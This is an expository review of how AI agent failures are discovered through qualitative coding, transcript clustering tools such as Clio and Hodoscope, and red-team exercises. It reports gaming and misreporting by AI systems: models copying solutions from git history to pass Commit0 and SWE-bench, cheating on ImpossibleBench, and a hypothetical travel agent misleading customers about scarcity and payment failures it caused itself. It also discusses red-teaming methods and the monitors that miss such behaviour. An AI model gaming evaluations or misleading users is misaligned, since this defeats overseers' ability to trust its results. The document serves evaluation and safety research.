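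The method's biggest gap is that it can miss failures that users like. Flattery, for example, can improve a user's mood even when the accompanying advice is bad. Sheahan reports that the models sometimes found problems that users hadn't noticed, but only when something in the conversation caused them to examine it. In one case, ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. Sheahan calls this "a fortunate catch", since the models examined the conversation only because the message itself expressed distress.

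### Models and people on ordinary text

Qualitative researchers have compared human and model coding more directly, usually on interviews, surveys or online discussions. According to *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026), the clearest pattern in this literature is that models apply a fixed codebook more reliably than they do open coding.

*Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Coding in Medical Education Research* (2026) found a large difference between open coding and applying an existing codebook. Three medical students coded a one-hour discussion among other students about software that simulates patients, and they agreed on 49 codes. GPT-4o open-coded the same discussion and produced 137 codes, of which 43 matched human codes, 36 were reasonable alternatives and 58 were unreasonable. It missed 21 of the 49 human codes, including most of those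 that contrasted the software with real clinical encounters. When it applied the human codebook instead, its average kappa was 0.71.

Two of the students who had written the human codes decided which of GPT-4o's codes were reasonable, so they may have favoured their own reading. GPT-4o is also several generations old. But its mistakes in applying the codebook are still relevant to coding transcripts. It sometimes failed to connect a remark with the one before it, and it treated features that students had only suggested as ones they had experienced.

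Other comparisons are more favourable to models. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), evaluators who didn't know which codes came from a person preferred the model's codes in 58 of 95 choices, often because those codes were concise and specific. In *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (2026), GPT-5.4 and five people coded 903 answers from a survey of PhD students. The researchers measured how similarly two coders grouped the answers, on a scale where 0 is the similarity expected by chance and 1 is identical grouping. Pairs of people scored 0.68, and pairs of a person and the model scored 0.61.

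Neither result shows that a model detects unusual things. A well-worded code can still omit what matters in a passage. A score over 903 answers depends mainly on common themes, so missing a problem mentioned in two answers would barely lower it.

*Processes Matter* (Chen, Lotsos and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at which codes models miss. It compared four human coders with five ways of using GPT-4o on 127 chat messages between designers and users of a physics app. When GPT-4o coded whole stretches of conversation, it produced only 47 or 60 codes, many of them broad. When it coded each message separately, it produced at least 240 and found the vast majority of the human codes.

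GPT-4o was less likely than human coders to notice how messages related to one another. For example, human coders produced the code "change of topic without responding". When a designer said that mechanics experiments would "have to wait", GPT-4o's codes included "manage user expectations" and "set timeline for mechanics experiments". A human coder also wrote that the reply to the request was vague. Many agent failures are similar, in that a message looks fine until the reader compares it with an earlier one or notices what it leaves out.

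Language models may be particularly weak at coding difficult passages. In *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding*, Parfenova, Marfurt and colleagues (2025) found that people coded complex sentences well and did worse on simple ones, while six small open models did the opposite. Three experts rated codes for only 15 sentences, so this is weak evidence about current models. The experts also rated some of the models' codes lower than the human codes, even though the models' codes were closer to an agreed reference answer. Matching a reference is therefore an imperfect measure of good coding. It can also penalise discovery, because a code that people didn't write may still be a valid interpretation (*Agent-as-Peer-Debriefer*, 2026).

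Unusual codes can also disappear after the model has written them. Parfenova, Graus and Pfeffer (2026), in *From Quotes to Concepts*, asked three models to group codes from Dutch parliamentary debates into categories. The models left out whatever they couldn't place, and the final categories covered only about 20% of what the speakers had said. Requesting a list of codes that fit nowhere, as AutoTraceGT does, is a sensible precaution as long as somebody reads the list.

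### Ways to divide the work

Researchers who took part in *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* (2025) wanted people to stay involved in open coding. One group warned that a model can produce so many codes that checking them becomes a burden. Reading the 1,568 codes from OPPO's five models at half a minute each would take about 13 hours, not including time to read the transcripts.

One option is for people to write the codebook and a model to apply it. The medical education study supports this for most codes, but 16 of the 49 fell short of the researchers' target kappa of 0.60. The study also proposes using the model to suggest extra codes. The 36 reasonable alternatives show what this could add, although people had to sort them from 58 unreasonable ones.

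A model can also help people revise definitions they have already written. In *Bridging Human and Machine Perspectives* (Jiang, Corrigan and colleagues, 2025), two researchers and GPT-4o looked for one theme, relationships formed through the arts, in ten interview segments. GPT-4o flagged a friendship between a student and the school's janitor, who shared an interest in poetry. Both researchers had missed it, and after some disagreement they widened their definition to include it. On 100 new segments, GPT-4o flagged 88% of those the researchers had marked, and about 21% to 24% of the segments it flagged were ones they had not marked. The theme was known in advance, but the same kind of discussion could help the travel team decide what belongs in a new category.

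For open coding itself, Chen and colleagues recommend that people and models code in parallel, because each found things the other didn't. The travel company's reader could do this with 30 random transcripts, writing her own codes before she looks at the model's. She would then reread the passages that only one of them had coded. If the model had coded run 2 as "warns of scarcity" without a code for the agent's own holds, she would know to keep reading some long runs herself.

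## How does automated clustering find failure categories, and what does it miss?

If the travel company's reader and a model both code 30 transcripts, 3,970 of that month's transcripts remain unread. Clustering sorts the whole collection first, so that a person can choose what to read. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. A language model writes a short summary of each transcript, or of each action within it.
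2. A second model converts each summary into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. An algorithm groups embeddings that lie close together into clusters.
4. A language model reads some members of each cluster and names it.
5. A person opens transcripts from the clusters that look interesting and decides whether they contain a failure.

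Anthropic uses one such system, Clio, to study conversations with its model Claude. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of sorting 100,000 conversations at $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. Open-coding an agent's transcript with a language model can cost nearly four cents, although agent transcripts are usually much longer than chats.

### What the summary leaves out

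Clustering can only use information that is in the summaries. The table shows how a model might summarise four of the travel runs in answer to three questions.

| Run | What did the customer want? | What did the agent do? | Where did its information come from? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | a flight to Oslo | warned that seats were running out | a seat count lowered by its own holds |
| 4 | a flight to Rome | warned that fares would rise | no source |
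| 5 | a train | offered only afternoon trains | its own calendar entry |
| 7 | to pay for a booking | blamed the bank | a card block that it had caused |

The first two questions would probably group runs 2 and 4 together, which was the reader's first mistake. Only the third groups runs 2, 5 and 7, and only if the summarising model traces the information back to its source. For run 2, the model could truthfully write "the latest search result", which would lose the connection to the holds before clustering began.

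If a system clusters transcripts without summarising them first, subject matter can easily dominate the clusters. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that embeds each step of a transcript directly. In one test, four agents checked 2,737 warnings from a program that scans code for security holes. The agents' steps clustered by what the code was about, such as database queries or redirects, rather than by what the agents were doing. Dar used keyword rules to sort the steps by behaviour, but somebody has to write those rules.

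### How many clusters?

Clio groups transcripts with k-means. The user chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm places k centres among the embeddings. It assigns each embedding to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats these two steps until the clusters stop changing. Every transcript ends up in a cluster, even if it resembles nothing else in the collection.

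Suppose 40 of the 4,000 travel transcripts contain the reader's main failure. With 10 clusters, the average cluster has 400 members, so even if all 40 were in the same cluster, they would make up only a tenth of it. If a model names that cluster after reading eight random members, there is a 43% chance that none of the eight contains the failure, and a single case would hardly change the name. With 100 clusters, the 40 could form their own cluster, or they could be split among clusters for seats, calendars and cards. Somebody would also have to check 100 names.

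Tamkin and colleagues see conversations as a continuous range, within which k-means marks out neighbourhoods, and they don't claim that these clusters are natural kinds. The number of clusters is therefore not evidence of how many failure categories exist.

Another common algorithm, HDBSCAN, finds densely packed regions and labels everything outside them as noise. It determines the number of clusters itself, but the user sets the minimum cluster size. If the minimum is ten, six cases of a new failure can't form a cluster of their own. *ProbeLLM* (2026) applies HDBSCAN to descriptions of failures. It then shows the model that names the clusters some failures from the edge of each one, each paired with a similar case that the tested model got right. Like the near misses in a codebook, these pairs help define where the category ends.

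Naming a cluster can make it look more meaningful than it is. *OmicsBench* (2026), a test of agents on long bioinformatics projects, had a model name each cluster from its eight most central descriptions and three from its edge. One resulting category covers agents that test only the genes on a list they wrote themselves, and so cannot find a gene they left off it. This category is specific enough to build a test around, but the researchers set aside three other clusters because they captured no failure by the agents.

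*The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of agents that must combine what each knows, banned words such as "verify", "share" and "communicate" from cluster names, probably because they would fit almost any failed conversation. The researchers then sorted their 16 clusters into four stages from an existing theory of conversation. The final categories are therefore partly deductive, although the prompt that produced the first descriptions listed no failure types.

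### Why a tidy cluster can mislead

Researchers in image recognition had already faced this problem in slice discovery, the search for subsets of data that share a feature and on which a model does badly. For example, a model that looks for collapsed lungs in X-rays may learn to rely on chest drains, which doctors insert as treatment, and miss patients who don't have one yet. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) embeds images and text in the same space, clusters the images by content and by the model's errors, and uses the text to describe each cluster. It found the weak slice in 36% of 1,235 test settings with a known weakness, and produced the slice's exact name in 35% of settings.

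Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether such clusters lead people to correct conclusions. They showed 15 computer science students sets of 20 images and asked them to describe where an object-recognition model did badly. The researchers then collected new images that matched each description and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its average for that type of object.

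By this standard, 73% of the descriptions based on Domino's clusters were correct, compared with 49% for a second algorithm, PlaneSpot, and 35% for random samples of the model's errors. Only Domino's advantage over the random samples was statistically significant.

Descriptions that fitted most of a cluster were no more likely to be correct than descriptions in general. Of those that matched at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% for both algorithms' clusters overall. Three people described each cluster, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the clusters.

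Johnson and colleagues suspect that the algorithms mislead because they favour examples the model gets wrong. If a model recognises most trains in snow but misses a few, an algorithm that collects the misses will produce a convincing cluster of snowy trains, and the viewer will conclude that snow is the problem. Similarly, a cluster of failed travel runs that all involve the calendar doesn't show that the calendar causes failures. Someone has to check how often the agent uses the calendar without trouble.

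### Patterns that no single transcript shows

Clustering is most useful when each transcript looks harmless on its own. Clio found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, found that they were working together to abuse the service, and removed them. A search for identical text could have missed some of this activity because the wording varied.

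Clio has also revealed failures by models, not just misuse by people. Tamkin and colleagues compared how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged the conversations in each cluster with how concerning Claude rated them. The classifiers often flagged harmless requests for help with CVs and harmless conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. Someone writing tests for a safety classifier might think of CVs, because they are full of personal details, but probably wouldn't think of Dungeons & Dragons.

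Users of Taxi found five problems in working agents this way. In one, a search tool reported "no matches" for valid search patterns that it couldn't handle. The agents tried something else and often finished their tasks, so no single run looked faulty. The problem became visible when enough similar failed searches, perhaps hundreds, formed a distinct cluster. In another, agents rediscovered the same fact about their company's systems thousands of times; each lookup was minor, but together they were wasteful.

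Dar presents these cases as anecdotes and doesn't compare clustering with simpler methods. One of the five was an expired access token that caused login failures in many unrelated runs. Counting error messages would probably have revealed it, but would have missed the faulty search, because the tool reported no error.

### Hodoscope: comparing groups of agents

Clio and Taxi can leave a person with hundreds of clusters to inspect. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) narrow the search by comparing groups of runs, such as different models on one benchmark or one model on different tasks. They expect misbehaviour to vary between groups. For example, if a benchmark has a loophole, they expect some models to exploit it more than others, which would make those models' actions look different.

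Hodoscope works with single actions. A language model summarises each tool call in two lines, saying what the agent did and why it probably did it. The instructions tell the model to leave out the names of files, libraries and functions, so that the same kind of action in two projects gets nearly the same summary. Hodoscope embeds the summaries and lays them out on a flat map, with similar actions close together. It then estimates how densely each group's actions occupy each part of the map, and calculates

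Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (1/(K − 1)) × Σ f_h(p)

Here f_g(p) is the density of group g at point p, K is the number of groups, and the sum runs over every group h other than g. The formula subtracts the average density of the other groups at p from the density of group g there.

Suppose the travel company compares three versions of its agent, using the share of actions in a small region of the map as a stand-in for density. If the region holds 6% of the new version's actions, and 1% and 3% of the older versions' actions, the difference between the new version's share and the older versions' average is 6 − 2 = 4 percentage points. If the region holds 6% of each version's actions, the difference is zero.

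The map shows positive differences in red, and a person clicks on points there to read the original tool calls. Hodoscope can also suggest a reading order. It starts with the action that has the largest difference, then favours actions that have a large difference and lie far from those already chosen, so that the person doesn't read many similar actions. A red region only suggests where to look, and the person still has to decide whether the behaviour is wrong.

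### The flaw in Commit0

Commit0 is a benchmark in which most of a software project's code is removed and an agent has to write it again. When Zhong and colleagues compared 15 models on it, one region stood out for MiniMax-M2.5. The model was copying the original code from the project's git history, the record of past changes.

OpenHands, which includes Commit0 in its ranking of coding models, fixed the flaw by giving agents a copy of the project without its history. *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index* (Neubig, 2026) reports the results before and after the fix.

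| Model | Score before | Score after | Runtime before | Runtime after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

The evidence of copying is strongest for MiniMax-M2.5, which lost more than half its score and took nearly four times as long. The scores are all multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the benchmark had 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 went from solving eight tasks to three, and each of the other models solved two fewer. A model can easily solve two fewer tasks by chance when it repeats a test, so the smaller drops are weaker evidence.

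Jacob Kahn had already reported a similar loophole in SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, in September 2025. But the Commit0 flaw remained open until Hodoscope found it, so it was unanticipated in the sense used here. Neubig blames the benchmark's setup rather than the model, which used an available shortcut. Copying the answer was still unwanted behaviour, because the benchmark was meant to test whether the agent could write the code.

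### How much reading it saves

Zhong and colleagues also measured how many actions a person would have to read to find the first confirmed case of cheating. They used Commit0 and two test beds with known problems. One was ImpossibleBench, whose coding tasks an agent can pass only by cheating. They compared GPT-5's behaviour there with its behaviour on the original, solvable tasks. The other was SWE-bench, where an outdated setup had left future fixes visible in the git history. There they compared iQuest-Coder-V1 with four other models.

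| | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | iQuest on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in the group under suspicion | 940 | 26,375 | 4,006 |
| Share that clearly involved cheating | 17.3% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Actions read with Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Actions read with Hodoscope, without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Actions read with HDBSCAN | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Actions read at random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

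Hodoscope reduced the required reading by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with random selection. Comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. In the other two test beds, the cheating was concentrated enough to stand out within the suspect model's own actions.

HDBSCAN did worse than random selection on the iQuest runs, even though the researchers had used the correct answers to choose its settings. They fitted it to the other models' actions and ranked iQuest's actions by how poorly they matched those. This ranked both isolated oddities and actions that formed a pattern specific to iQuest near the top. Hodoscope also checks whether the suspect group repeats a behaviour, which helps distinguish a pattern from a one-off oddity.

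Hodoscope also worked better when it embedded summaries of the actions. When it embedded the raw actions instead, the first case on the iQuest runs moved from third place to 31st. Weaker models for summarising and embedding worked nearly as well as stronger ones, so the instructions probably mattered more than the choice of model.

The Commit0 result looks less impressive once the suspect model is known, because someone reading MiniMax-M2.5's actions at random would find a case of cheating after about six. Hodoscope's main contribution was to single out that model. Finding a case by reading actions at random from all 15 models would have taken about 113 actions on average if none of the others had cheated.

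These counts hold only if the person recognises cheating when they see it, and an LLM judge may not. Zhong and colleagues showed a Claude Opus 4.6 judge an action in which iQuest read the git history to retrieve the correct repair. The judge called it "a routine investigation step", but once they described the known exploit, it identified the problem immediately.

This is only one example, and a person shown the same action might also have judged it acceptable, since programmers often read a project's history for good reasons. But Hodoscope could find the behaviour without classifying it as cheating, because it only needed the summaries to show that one model read the history far more than the others.

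A person can then describe the discovered behaviour to a judge, although this doesn't always help. The researchers added six examples from Hodoscope to a judge's instructions and measured how well it separated cheating from honest runs, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 0.619 to 0.684, but GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 0.967 to 0.926. With the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, GPT-5.4-mini's detection rate fell from 86% to 58%. The examples may have narrowed the model's focus to those kinds of cheating.

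### FailureScope and its low score

*FailureScope* (Saban, June 2026) clusters test questions mainly by which models fail them. Each question gets a row of 18 entries, one for each model, showing which models passed. Two questions end up close together if the same models fail both, even if one is about science and the other about arithmetic. The wording of the questions has only a small influence.

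From 1,253 questions that at least one leading model failed, Saban obtained 25 clusters with an average silhouette score of 0.119. The silhouette score measures how well items fit their clusters. For each item it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the item's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means that the clusters are compact and far apart, and a negative score means that the item is closer to another cluster than to its own. A score of 0.119 means that a question is only about 12% closer to its own cluster than to the next one. Many questions must lie near a boundary, and a small change in the method could move them across it.

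The results changed with the method. Giving the wording more influence produced 14 clusters and a higher score, 0.28, but left 24% of the questions as noise, compared with 3% in the version Saban chose. A repeat of the chosen version produced 23 clusters. Saban split one cluster in two because it was so large, with 278 questions.

To show that the clusters weren't accidental, Saban shuffled each model's passes and failures among the questions 1,000 times and recalculated the score. No shuffled version scored as high as the real data. But the test kept the clusters the algorithm had fitted to the real data, so the shuffled data were bound to fit them worse. A fairer test would find new clusters in each shuffled version.

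Clusters with unclear boundaries can still be useful for choosing test questions. With 50 questions spread across the clusters, Saban ranked a new model's weaknesses with an agreement of 0.81 with the true ranking, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.34 for 50 random questions. This comparison somewhat favours the clusters, because the weaknesses are ranked by those same clusters. With 500 questions, some other ways of choosing them did better.

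FailureScope gives much less help in explaining failures. In a separate set of 630 agent runs, an LLM judge marked one kind of attack as successful in 73% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, although no agent had sent any data. Saban read the transcripts to learn why and found that the agents had described the malicious script without running it. The results had only nine rows, one for each combination of attack and model, so the mismatch was visible without clustering.

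### Failures that clustering misses

Hodoscope looks for differences between groups, so it can't reveal a failure that is equally common in all of them. If all three versions of the travel agent mistake their own holds for other customers' bookings equally often, the difference is zero. Weak checking, which Cemri and colleagues found in successful runs as well as failed ones, could easily go unnoticed for the same reason. A team can sometimes find such a failure with a different comparison, such as runs with holds against runs without them, but it must already suspect that holds are involved.

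Checking agents against an answer key can also reveal failures they share. In Dar's test, all four agents were wrong about 574 of the security warnings, compared with about 120 expected if their errors were independent. Clustering the warnings by subject showed that every agent was right only about a quarter of the time on two subjects, web pages and network connections. But 265 of the 574 warnings came from a single project whose answer key looked doubtful. This approach would also miss the problem in the Lyon run, because the run's total was correct.

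Failures that are worded like normal behaviour are even harder for clustering to find. In run 2, the agent placed a hold, searched for seats and told the customer that few were left. Hodoscope would summarise these as three ordinary actions and group each with thousands of similar, harmless ones. The search in run 8, where the agent allowed for its own hold, would get almost the same summary as the search in run 2. The failure lies in how the steps relate, and clustering them separately discards that information.

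Some newer systems therefore have a language model judge similarity. *ProbeAgent* (2026) gives a model the explanation, trigger and fix for each of two failures, and asks whether the failures share a mechanism. It accepts a category description only if the description covers every failure in the cluster and excludes the most similar failures outside it. This method could separate runs 2 and 4 if someone had already diagnosed them correctly. It also takes more computation, since comparing every pair among 1,000 failures would require 499,500 judgements.

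The research lab Transluce has changed its tool Docent in a similar direction. When Docent was released in 2025, users would describe a behaviour, search for it, and cluster the results. The tool helped to find software packages missing from a cybersecurity benchmark, and adding them raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%. It also helped to reveal that GPT-4o wrote nonsense about "chestnut facts" after repeated failures. Transluce no longer recommends search and clustering as the main way to use Docent. Instead, the user's coding agent writes an analysis plan with steps for reading, clustering and drawing the results together, which brings the tool closer to axial coding by a language model.

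Very rare failures may never form a cluster. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a misbehaviour confined to one run may not show up on their map. At AISI, the most serious sequence of actions came from one run out of 122. K-means would put such a run in the nearest cluster, and it would probably never reach the naming model. HDBSCAN might at least label it as noise, so teams using HDBSCAN should read some of the noise before discarding it.

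## What does red-team brainstorming find that reading transcripts does not?

Reading, coding and clustering can find a failure only if some transcript already contains it. Suppose someone at the travel company wonders whether the agent would tell a stranger where a customer is staying. The team can't learn this from the month's 4,000 transcripts, because nobody has asked the agent. They can find out in an afternoon by playing a caller who says she is the customer's wife and has lost the hotel's address. If the agent gives it to her, the team has found a failure before it harmed anyone.

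Red teaming adds this only if somebody thinks of the situation. The same team would probably not have thought to test whether the agent recognises its own holds.

### Where the ideas come from

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who tried to make language models misbehave. The interviews took place in the weeks after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and the interviewees included security specialists, academics, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Using grounded theory, the researchers open-coded the interviews into 265 codes, grouped these into 16 categories and then organised them around one core activity.

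Few participants worked through a list of possible failures. Most attacked models out of curiosity or for fun, and one described a "trance state of trial and error" that could last an hour or two. Another found it hard to know what to try, but was "full of ideas" once someone gave them a goal.

Participants got many of their ideas from other people, borrowing and modifying examples from a small online community. One participant compared the community to improvised theatre, with everyone playing with the same idea over and over. Even a professional red team went back to what Twitter users had been doing when it needed new tools. Borrowing spreads good ideas quickly, but many people may end up testing variations of the same few.

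Most participants kept no structured record of their prompts or the model's replies, though many thought they should. People shared their successes as screenshots, so outsiders didn't see the failed attempts. Without those, nobody can tell whether a model resists a certain kind of attack or no one has tried it.

Companies tend to be more systematic. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team starts from the harm a product could do, given its abilities and its users, and works backwards to how that harm might come about. The travel agent can spend money, read calendars and send messages, and each ability could lead to several harms. The team also plays ordinary users. In one operation, its members posed as people in distress while talking to a chatbot, including someone who had lost a loved one.

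Other red teams may know less about their users. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of 15 red teamers, found that few used user research to decide which harms to look for, and that some tried to stand in for users themselves. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) presents a tool for developing attacks from invented personas, which one tester said felt like "collaborative brainstorming". A persona can only widen the search as far as its author understands the people it represents.

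### Failures that someone has to provoke

Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that red teaming can discover new categories of harm, whereas benchmarks measure harms that people have already defined. In one operation, Microsoft's team connected a language model to speech software to test whether the combined system could run a telephone scam from start to finish. The prototype suggested that it could. Transcripts of people typing to the same model would not have shown this, because the danger came from combining the model with other tools.

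Another operation tested an image generator for gender bias. The team wrote prompts about people such as secretaries and bosses without giving their gender, generated 50 images from each prompt, and counted the men and women. A user who asks for one picture of a boss and gets a man has no reason to complain, because the bias appears only when somebody repeats the request, which few users would do.

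Neither telephone scams nor gender bias was a new idea. Strictly speaking, a failure is no longer unanticipated once someone suggests it in a brainstorming session. The session can still be valuable because it adds to the team's list of failures to look for. But a complete surprise occurs only when the model does something the tester wasn't looking for, and the tester has to read the transcript closely to notice it.

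The best general evidence for red teaming comes from *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), which is critical of the practice. The paper examined six exercises, mostly by AI companies. In every one, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Companies may be less likely to publicise an exercise that finds nothing, so published exercises are probably more successful than average.

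### What 38,961 attacks left out

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) kept the failed attempts from an early exercise, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to attack language models made by Anthropic, giving them open-ended instructions and a short list of example topics. Before each conversation, the worker wrote a sentence or so about the plan, and afterwards rated how well it had worked. The workers considered about 35% of the 38,961 attacks successful.

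The models are long out of date, but the data still show what a large group of people thought of trying. The researchers mapped the conversations by similarity and labelled the clusters by hand. Besides the expected attempts to get offensive remarks, they found a small cluster about animal abuse and another in which workers sought misinformation in subtle ways.

Reviewers then labelled 1,000 of the attacks, choosing up to two of 20 topics for each. The topics came from published lists, content moderation guidelines and the 100 most harmful conversations in the data. Even so, "Other" was a common label, which Ganguli and colleagues took as a sign that no fixed list was likely to be complete. Open coding the attacks labelled "Other" would have been a natural next step.

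The reviewers also disagreed about which attacks had worked. On a five-point scale, agreement among three reviewers and the original attacker was only 0.32 (by a version of kappa for more than two raters). It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. The number of attacks counted as successful therefore depends a good deal on who rates them.

The 38,961 attacks were also less varied than their number suggests. About 50 workers wrote roughly 80% of them. Some of these workers reused one request with different words filled in, which let them earn more quickly because they were paid by the task. The researchers saw no attempts to obtain harmful code, although Anthropic had trained the models partly on code. Anthropic's own staff, attacking the models informally, found a successful type of attack that was missing from the crowdworkers' data. More attacks from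 the same workers might never have filled these gaps. Ganguli and colleagues thought experts might have filled them, or that the instructions could have mentioned code, but they had kept the instructions vague to encourage creativity.

### Who takes part, and what they are told

"Red teaming" can refer to very different amounts of work. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined in 2024, crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while some expert teams worked for six or seven months. Some teams investigated one risk, and others looked for anything "harmful". People with little time kept returning to risks where they could succeed quickly, so more complicated ones may have gone untested. The researchers also reviewed 104 papers and found no agreed definition. Only four of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed called their activity red teaming, and the interviewees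 used at least 25 names for it.

Readers therefore learn little from a company's statement that it has red-teamed its model unless the company also reports who took part, how long they had and what they tried. Feffer and colleagues published a list of questions for such reports to answer. Only three of the six exercises they studied had released any examples of the harmful behaviour found. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a red team's failure to find a risk doesn't mean the risk is low.

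Red-teaming instructions can affect how often attacks succeed, even when the attacker is always the same. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave one AI attacker 45 versions of the instructions from five real exercises and ran 22,500 attacks on five models. The versions differed in which area of harm they named (loss of autonomy, physical harm or psychological harm) and how precisely they named it. Changing the area typically shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model.

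Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, in 21.7% of cases compared with 14.4%. This result is less certain because it compares only five sets of instructions, which also differed in other ways. The main measure was how often attacks succeeded, not how many kinds of failure they revealed. Examples could raise the success rate while making the attacks more alike, which would make the attacks less useful for finding unanticipated failures.

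The effect on what people look for is easier to see in *STAR*, by Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024). They gave 225 red teamers instructions that a program had assembled from parts such as a rule the model should break, a use for the model and sometimes a demographic group. They then compared four sets of conversations by sorting samples of them into 20 clusters. The sets were their own, one from Ganguli and colleagues' exercise, one from a public exercise at DEF CON, a hacker conference, and one of conversations in which real users had flagged something undesirable. The table gives the share of each set that fell into five of the clusters.

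| Theme | Ganguli and colleagues | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 30.1% |
| Image analysis and software | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% | 13.5% |
| Help with malicious acts | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Gender and race bias | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25.5% | 2.1% |
| Passwords and account security | 0.2% | 12.3% | 0.3% | 2.6% |

Advice, image analysis and software make up 44% of the conversations that users flagged, but less than 1% of the red-team conversations. The red teams also concentrated on different themes from one another. In STAR, the emphasis on bias came directly from the instructions.

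The comparison has several weaknesses. The conversations involved different models, and only some products accept images. The clusters show what people talked about, not how the model failed, and the red-team sets include attacks that didn't work. Still, this is probably the closest anyone has come to comparing the methods. No published study seems to have had separate groups brainstorm, code and cluster the failures of the same model.

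*Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (2026) compares testing with later use of the same chatbots, though without a separate coding team. Educators built the chatbots for teaching, tested them, and then let other people use them, which produced more than 17,000 messages in all. The educators' tests covered 91% of the intended kinds of use that later appeared, but only 26% of the adversarial kinds, such as trying to get answers or a ghostwritten essay.

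In 92% of the cases where users got a chatbot to hand over answers, the educator had already forbidden it to do so. The educators had anticipated the failure, so they knew the rule was needed, but they hadn't tried to break it themselves. Reading the users' transcripts revealed the failures and the kinds of attack the tests had missed, and the study recommends basing future tests on them.

### Estimating what two teams both missed

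The overlap between the findings of Huang and colleagues' two annotators gave a rough estimate of the errors that both had missed. The same calculation applies to two red teams that attack a model without consulting each other. Suppose the travel company hires two teams. Team A finds 12 failure categories and Team B finds 10, with six on both lists, so together they have found 16. Team A found six of Team B's ten categories, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the categories that exist, its 12 imply a total of 20:

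n₁ × n₂ / m = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of categories each team found, and m is the number both found. Four categories would remain unseen. Software engineers have long used this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many defects an inspection has missed. Unlike Good-Turing and Chao1, it doesn't require a random sample of transcripts, which a red team can't provide.

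The estimate is imprecise because the counts are small. A version that corrects for small counts gives 19.4, with a 95% interval from 16, the number already found, to about 25. The method also assumes that the teams work independently and that every category is equally easy to find. Suppose there are 42 categories, 12 easy to think of and 30 hard.

| | Categories that exist | Team A finds | Team B finds | Expected on both lists |
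|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 12 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Hard | 30 | 3 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 42 | 12 | 10 | 6.2 |

The estimate is now 12 × 10 / 6.2, or about 19, which is less than half the true total. Both teams find the easy categories, so they overlap more, and a larger overlap lowers the estimate. Teams that think alike will usually get an estimate that is too low. Two groups that learned from the same online community could agree closely and both miss everything the community hasn't thought of.

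The estimate can also be too high. If Team A looks only for security problems and Team B only for bad advice, they will share few findings, which raises the estimate. False findings raise it too. If two of Team B's ten categories aren't real failures, and so weren't on Team A's list, removing them lowers the estimate from 20 to 16.

The teams must also decide which of their categories are the same. With five matches instead of six, the estimate is 24, and with seven it is 17. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) shows how hard this can be. Two AI models searched the same collection of Slovak web pages for defects. Both reported a large group of junk pages, consisting of exactly the same 1.4 million documents. Both also reported Czech pages mislabelled as Slovak, but only 9% of the documents that either model identified were on both lists, so whether these two findings match depends on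 whether one compares the descriptions or the documents.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured the overlap between human red teams in this way. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested capture-recapture on a related problem with a known answer, counting an agent's actions from three incomplete logs. When each log lost records at random, the 95% interval contained the true number about 95% of the time. When records of actions that one log could never show were 1.2 times as likely to go missing, this fell to 19%, and the intervals were barely wider. A narrow interval is therefore no evidence that two red teams were independent. If the teams have similar backgrounds, the company should treat the estimate as a minimum.

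### Coding the attacks

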